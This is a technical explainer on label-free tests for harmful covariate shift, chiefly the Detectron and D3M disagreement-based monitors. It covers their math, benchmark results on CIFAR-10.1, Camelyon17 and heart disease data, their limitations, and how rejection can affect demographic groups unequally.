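A fall in the acceptance rate shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the classifier still labels them correctly. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces a test for harmful shift, the Detectron, which adapts Rejectron's search for consistent classifiers that disagree. It trains new classifiers to do well on the training distribution while contradicting the deployed classifier on a sample of unlabelled inputs. The test raises an alarm if contradicting the deployed classifier is much easier on this sample than on one from the training distribution.

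### Harmful covariate shift

Classifiers often work on inputs somewhat outside their training data. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, and it was about equally accurate at every angle they tested between −5 and 85 degrees. A shift from 40 to 50 degrees would therefore be harmless, even though the network wasn't trained on 50-degree rotations.

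The Detectron paper defines harm using a class F of models and a limit on their loss under P. A covariate shift from P to Q is harmful if two or more models in F stay within that limit but are more likely to disagree with each other on an input from Q than on an input from P.

A shift can be harmful by this definition even if the deployed classifier f makes no errors, because when two models disagree on an input, at least one is wrong, but f may be right. In the earlier threshold example, the training labels allow any cut between 3 and 7, and f cuts at 5. New inputs at 4 and 6 make the shift harmful because consistent thresholds disagree about them, but if the correct cut is 5, f labels both correctly. "Harmful" therefore means that the training data no longer determine the labels, so we cannot assume that f is accurate.

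The definition also depends heavily on F. If F contains very flexible models, some pair that does well on P will disagree on almost any new region, so nearly every shift counts as harmful. In practice the Detectron is less sensitive than this, because it trains its classifiers only briefly and some disagreements are hard to learn.

### Training a classifier to disagree

A constrained disagreement classifier (CDC) is a model g from the same class as f, trained with the same algorithm. It must be about as accurate as f on new inputs from P. Within that constraint, it should disagree with f on as many inputs in the sample as possible.

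Rejectron already searches for such classifiers, but Ginsberg and colleagues name three obstacles to using it directly:

- It handles only two classes, where contradicting f simply means predicting the other label.
- It makes the training data count for more by copying them, which requires a dataset of about n² examples for n training inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion.
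- It has no protection against overfitting. A large network can memorize the opposite label for a handful of inputs without learning anything general about them.

For more than two classes, they replace the flipped label with a loss they call the disagreement cross-entropy. Let K be the number of classes and g_c(x) the probability that g assigns to class c. The loss for an input x from the new sample is

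D(x) = −(1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{c ≠ f(x)} log g_c(x).

This is ordinary cross-entropy with a target that spreads probability evenly over every class except the one f predicts. With two classes, it reduces to training on the label f does not predict.

Maximizing the ordinary cross-entropy for f's label would also push g away from that label, but this objective has no upper limit, so a few inputs could dominate training. The disagreement cross-entropy has a minimum of log(K − 1), which g reaches by giving f's label probability 0 and all other labels equal probabilities. If g still predicts f's label, the loss is at least log K. For three classes, these values are 0.69 and 1.10.

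The loss rewards uncertainty as well as disagreement, so training favors an uncertain g over one that confidently picks a different label. Suppose f predicts the third of three classes. If g gives the classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it confidently disagrees with f, and the loss is 2.31. The loss falls to 1.61 if g gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, even though g then agrees with f.

For models that cannot learn by gradient descent, such as decision trees, Ginsberg and colleagues copy each new input K − 1 times, once for each label that f did not predict. They give each copy its label and a weight of 1/(K − 1), which amounts to the same loss.

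### How much weight disagreement gets

The combined loss for n labelled training inputs and m new inputs is

L(g) = (1/(n + m)) · [Σ_training −log g_y(x) + λ · Σ_new D(x)],

where y is the correct label of a training input and λ is the weight on disagreement.

To choose λ, suppose g scores 1 point for each training input it labels correctly and λ points for each new input on which it contradicts f. Contradicting f on all m new inputs scores λm points. If λm is below 1, this cannot make up for mislabeling one more training input, so g contradicts f only where it can do so without losing accuracy on the training data. Ginsberg and colleagues choose λ = 1/(m + 1), and they report that it needs no tuning. With 50 new inputs, contradicting f on all of them scores 50/51 of a point.

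The argument counts right and wrong labels, but the network minimizes a cross-entropy, which does not strictly prioritize the training inputs. For example, there might be two classes and m = 50 new inputs, with f giving each predicted label a probability of 0.99. Lowering this probability to 0.49 on all 50 new inputs reduces the combined sum by about 3.9. Lowering the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.49 on one training input raises the sum by only 0.7, so the network could get five training inputs wrong and still lower the sum. The safeguard against this is a separate check on validation data from P, which stops training if accuracy there falls more than 5% below that of f.

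### The test

A single CDC may not find every possible disagreement, so the Detectron trains up to five in a row. For a sample of m inputs, the test has five steps:

1. Draw m inputs from P that played no part in training f.
2. Train a CDC to contradict f on these inputs. Set aside the inputs where it succeeds, train another CDC on the rest, and continue up to five CDCs.
3. Record the disagreement rate, which is the share of the m inputs on which at least one CDC contradicts f.
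4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with other random samples until there are 100 rates, and find their 95% quantile.
5. Carry out steps 2 and 3 on the new sample, and raise the alarm if its disagreement rate exceeds the quantile.

In the threshold example, two CDCs with cuts at 7 and 3.5 disagree with f on four of the six test inputs, so the disagreement rate is 67%. A sample from P would rarely contain inputs between 3 and 7, so its disagreement rate would usually be near zero. The test set's much higher rate would set off the alarm.

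Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs that the CDCs were trained to contradict f on. A large network can contradict f on some inputs from any sample by overfitting, but the 100 baseline runs overfit in the same way, so the quantile already allows for it. Ginsberg and colleagues also considered training on half of the new sample and measuring disagreement on the other half. They prove that this version is valid in principle, but with ten inputs it would leave only five for training and five for measuring disagreement.

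The false alarm rate can differ from 5% because 100 runs estimate the quantile only roughly. For a statistic without ties, the true rate would lie between about 2% and 11% in 95% of such calibrations. In a small sample of ten inputs, the disagreement rate can also take only 11 values, and a threshold between two of them may make the test stricter than intended.

The entropy version of the Detectron is less coarse. For each input, it averages the class probabilities of f and all the CDCs and computes the entropy of this average. It then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the entropies in the new sample with those from the baseline runs. The baseline runs also set the p-value threshold for raising an alarm.

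Suppose f gives its label a probability of 0.95 and there is a single CDC. If the CDC also gives that label 0.95, the entropy of the average is 0.20. If it gives 0.7, the predicted label is unchanged but the entropy rises to 0.46. If it gives 0.2, it disagrees with f and the entropy is 0.68. The disagreement rate counts only the last case, whereas the entropy also rises in the second.

### Detection rates on three datasets

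Ginsberg and colleagues tested three shifts that all made the deployed classifiers worse:

- **CIFAR-10.1** contains 2,000 new photographs that other researchers collected to match CIFAR-10. The two sets look alike, but the accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 87% to 77%.
- **Camelyon17** contains small images cut from scans of lymph node tissue, and the task is to find cancer that has spread. The training images came from three hospitals and the new ones from another, whose equipment gives visibly higher contrast. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%.
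- **UCI Heart Disease** contains records of 920 patients, with nine features such as age, blood pressure and type of chest pain. The classifier learned to diagnose heart disease from patients in Cleveland and Hungary, and the new patients came from Switzerland and Long Beach. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70 for boosted decision trees and from 0.85 to 0.42 for a small neural network.

The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random samples of 10 or 50 inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5%. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same data but not trained to disagree. The kernel test compares the two samples in a feature space learned for that comparison.

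| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 inputs | 50 | Camelyon17, 10 inputs | 50 | Heart disease, 10 inputs | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 4% | 16% | 89% | 11% | 66% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
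| Kernel test | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

The Detectron's clearest gain is on Camelyon17, where it reached a detection rate of 97% with ten images, compared with 42% for the best other method. On heart disease with ten patients, its entropy version reached 45%, compared with 15% for the best other methods. On CIFAR-10.1 with ten images, the Detectron led an ordinary ensemble by only four points, which is within the sampling error. With 50 images it led by 18 points.

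The heart disease comparison is not quite even, because the Detectron and the domain classifier used boosted trees while the other methods used the neural network. The Detectron's advantage also disappears with more data. The domain classifier caught up at 40 patients, and black box shift detection, the Mahalanobis distance and the ensemble caught up at 100.

A more serious gap is that none of the three experiments includes a harmless shift. They show that the Detectron detects harmful shifts from few inputs and seldom raises an alarm when nothing has changed, but they don't test whether it also avoids raising one when the inputs change and the classifier remains accurate. That ability is the reason to prefer it to an ordinary shift test.

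The CDCs can also be used as a selector that rejects an input if any of them disagrees with f. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy on the images where all models agreed rose as the ensemble grew, so the CDCs tended to disagree with f where it was wrong. Rejectron's guarantee does not cover this selector.

### The cost in training runs

Detectron trains up to five CDCs per sample, so the baseline requires up to 500 training runs and the test itself up to five more. On CIFAR-10, each run starts from the weights of f and lasts at most ten epochs (passes through the training data). Training f took 200 epochs, and all the Detectron runs together can take up to 5,050, about 25 times as many.

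A user can do the baseline runs before release because they need no new inputs. But the runs apply to only one sample size, and testing each later sample still requires new training and access to the labelled training data. This is easy for decision trees trained on a few hundred patients but awkward for a large network on a hospital computer.

Shorter training may be enough. In a separate experiment with samples of 100 images, Ginsberg and colleagues trained each CDC on a single batch. After ten batches, the disagreement rate separated CIFAR-10.1 from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly.

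### When the Detectron fails

If training runs too long, a large network can eventually learn to disagree with the original classifier on every input in any sample. The disagreement rates on familiar and new images then both approach 100%, so comparing them no longer helps detect a shift. In the experiment with single batches, the gap between the two rates was widest after about 50 batches and then shrank. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the rate on familiar data reaches about 50%.

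The test can miss a harmful shift if the class of models is too simple. If F contains only thresholds but the correct labelling is the interval from 5 to 20, as in the earlier example, no CDC can disagree with f on new inputs around 1,000. The test then raises no alarm, even though every prediction on those inputs is wrong. Ginsberg and colleagues show the same effect with straight lines fitted to classes that a curve separates. They call the limitation unavoidable, but note that such simple models often do badly on familiar data too, so users are less likely to deploy them.

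A class that is too flexible can instead raise unnecessary alarms. In one example, polynomials of degree 3 and above disagreed about points near the training data, while all suitable curves of degree 2 agreed about them. If the correct boundary has degree 2, these points don't warrant an alarm.

The test also cannot detect a change in what the labels mean. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of heart disease, some patients who were labeled ill would now be labeled healthy, although their measurements are the same. The Detectron uses only the measurements, so its disagreement rate does not change. Detecting this kind of shift requires new labels.

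### Monitoring without retraining

Krishnan's group later removed the need to train models after release. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) present disagreement-driven deterioration monitoring, or D3M, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. D3M replaces the network's last layer with one that outputs a normal distribution over the logits for each input instead of a single set of logits. The deployed model predicts the label with the highest average softmax probability over this distribution.

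To measure disagreement on a sample of m inputs, the monitor draws logits for each input, turns them into softmax probabilities and draws a label at random from these. It does this 5,000 times, each time computing the share of inputs whose drawn label differs from the deployed prediction, and keeps the largest share. Before release, the user computes this maximum for 1,000 random samples of held-out familiar data. After release, the monitor raises an alarm if the maximum for a new sample exceeds a chosen quantile of those 1,000 maxima. This takes only forward passes through the network, with no access to the training data.

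D3M resembles the Detectron less than their shared vocabulary suggests. It draws the logits independently for each input, so the 5,000 sets of labels do not come from 5,000 coherent classifiers. Unless the user rescales the logits with a temperature, the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is exactly 1 minus the network's average softmax confidence in that prediction. The largest share of differing labels in any set therefore depends only on the confidence scores. For 200 inputs, it is about 18% if each has a confidence of 0.9 and about 30% if each has a confidence of 0.8. The monitor is close to a test of average confidence, so it is likely to miss foreign inputs that the network labels confidently.

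The theory also has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues want to infer from increased disagreement that the deployed model makes more errors. Their lemma justifies this inference if the disagreement rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between P and Q, and ε is the model's error rate under P. But the probability of any event, including disagreement, can differ between P and Q by at most κ. The condition can therefore hold only if κ and ε are both zero, so the lemma covers no real shift. Their guarantee of few false alarms applies to shifts that do not increase disagreement, which are not the same as shifts that leave accuracy unchanged.

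On the three datasets above, D3M detected shifts about as often as the disagreement version of the Detectron, but less consistently. With 50 inputs, D3M's detection rate was 74% on CIFAR-10.1, 99% on Camelyon17 and 69% on heart disease, compared with the Detectron's 83%, 96% and 82%. On heart disease, the standard deviation between D3M's ten runs was 33 percentage points. With 200 inputs, its detection rate was at least 99% on all three datasets.

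These figures are biased in D3M's favor. D3M had a false alarm rate of up to 10%, while the Detectron's figures are identical to its 2022 results, which were at a rate of 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the settings partly by how well they detected the shift, which a user cannot do before the shift has happened. They left out the entropy version of the Detectron, which detected the shift in all the heart disease samples of size 50.

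### The hospital data

The most useful evidence on D3M comes from records of more than 200,000 patients in seven hospitals. A network used 900 features, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours, to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on one shift over time and one between age groups, with samples of 200 patients.

In the test of shift over time, the network was trained on records up to 2017, and the new samples came from each half-year between 2018 and 2021. The network's performance hardly changed over this period, so any alarm would have been false. D3M had a low false alarm rate and did better than the methods it was compared with. The Detectron experiments lacked this kind of test, though this one covers only one slow change in one set of hospitals.

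For the age shift, the network learned from patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died within 14 days. The new samples contained increasing shares of patients over 85, of whom 7.8% died. The network's performance dropped clearly as that share grew. All the methods detected this shift, including those that only test for changes in the inputs, so the result doesn't show that measuring disagreement was necessary.

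### Unequal rejection across groups

Shift tests and selectors can treat groups of people differently. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of light-skinned celebrities from the CelebA dataset, and the Detectron quickly flagged a shift when the new photographs showed people who were not light-skinned. The alarm was correct, since nobody had checked the classifier on such faces. But if a hospital withdraws a useful system wherever the alarm goes off, the patients there may get worse care than patients who resemble the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warned against using PQ learning in such cases, and Ginsberg and colleagues likewise say that a test of this kind does not excuse a failure to collect more varied data.

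Selectors that use confidence can also harm a group by accepting wrong predictions about its members. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the label. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

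Rejecting low-confidence inputs raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but it helped the group with the lowest accuracy less or not at all. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, where the task was to predict hair color, accuracy for the worst group fell as the classifier rejected more inputs.

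Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the confidence score if the prediction is correct and the negative of that score if it is wrong. A selector with threshold τ rejects every input with a margin between −τ and τ. Suppose the margins in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and τ is 1.

| Mean margin in the group | Accuracy without rejection | Accuracy among accepted inputs | Coverage |
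|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

The gap between the top two groups grows from 24 to 27 percentage points. In the bottom group, most predictions are wrong and the wrong ones tend to be more confident than the correct ones, so rejection removes correct answers faster than errors. Both weaker groups also get fewer answers.

Rejection can protect people from a bad classifier. Jones and colleagues point out that in medicine and criminal justice, a rejected case can go to a human expert. If the classifier errs on 40% of cases in a group and a specialist errs on 10%, referring a case from that group prevents more errors on average than referring one from a group the classifier serves well. A higher rejection rate then benefits the group as long as a specialist is available and the delay does little harm, but it hurts the group if nobody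 examines the rejected cases.

Whether a selector helps a group also depends on the classifier. Jones and colleagues trained other models with a method that reduces the worst group's error rate instead of the average error rate. These models had similar accuracy across groups before rejection, and rejecting low-confidence inputs then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires knowing each person's group during training, which is not always possible.

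Their experiments cover only selectors based on confidence. A distance score or a shift test may reject more people from a group that is rare in the training data, as the Detectron did with the CelebA faces. A shift test can also miss a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the inputs, a sample of 50 contains two or three of its members, too few to raise the overall disagreement rate by much. A user who knows the groups can run the test on each one separately and, with labelled data, compare coverage and selective risk between them.
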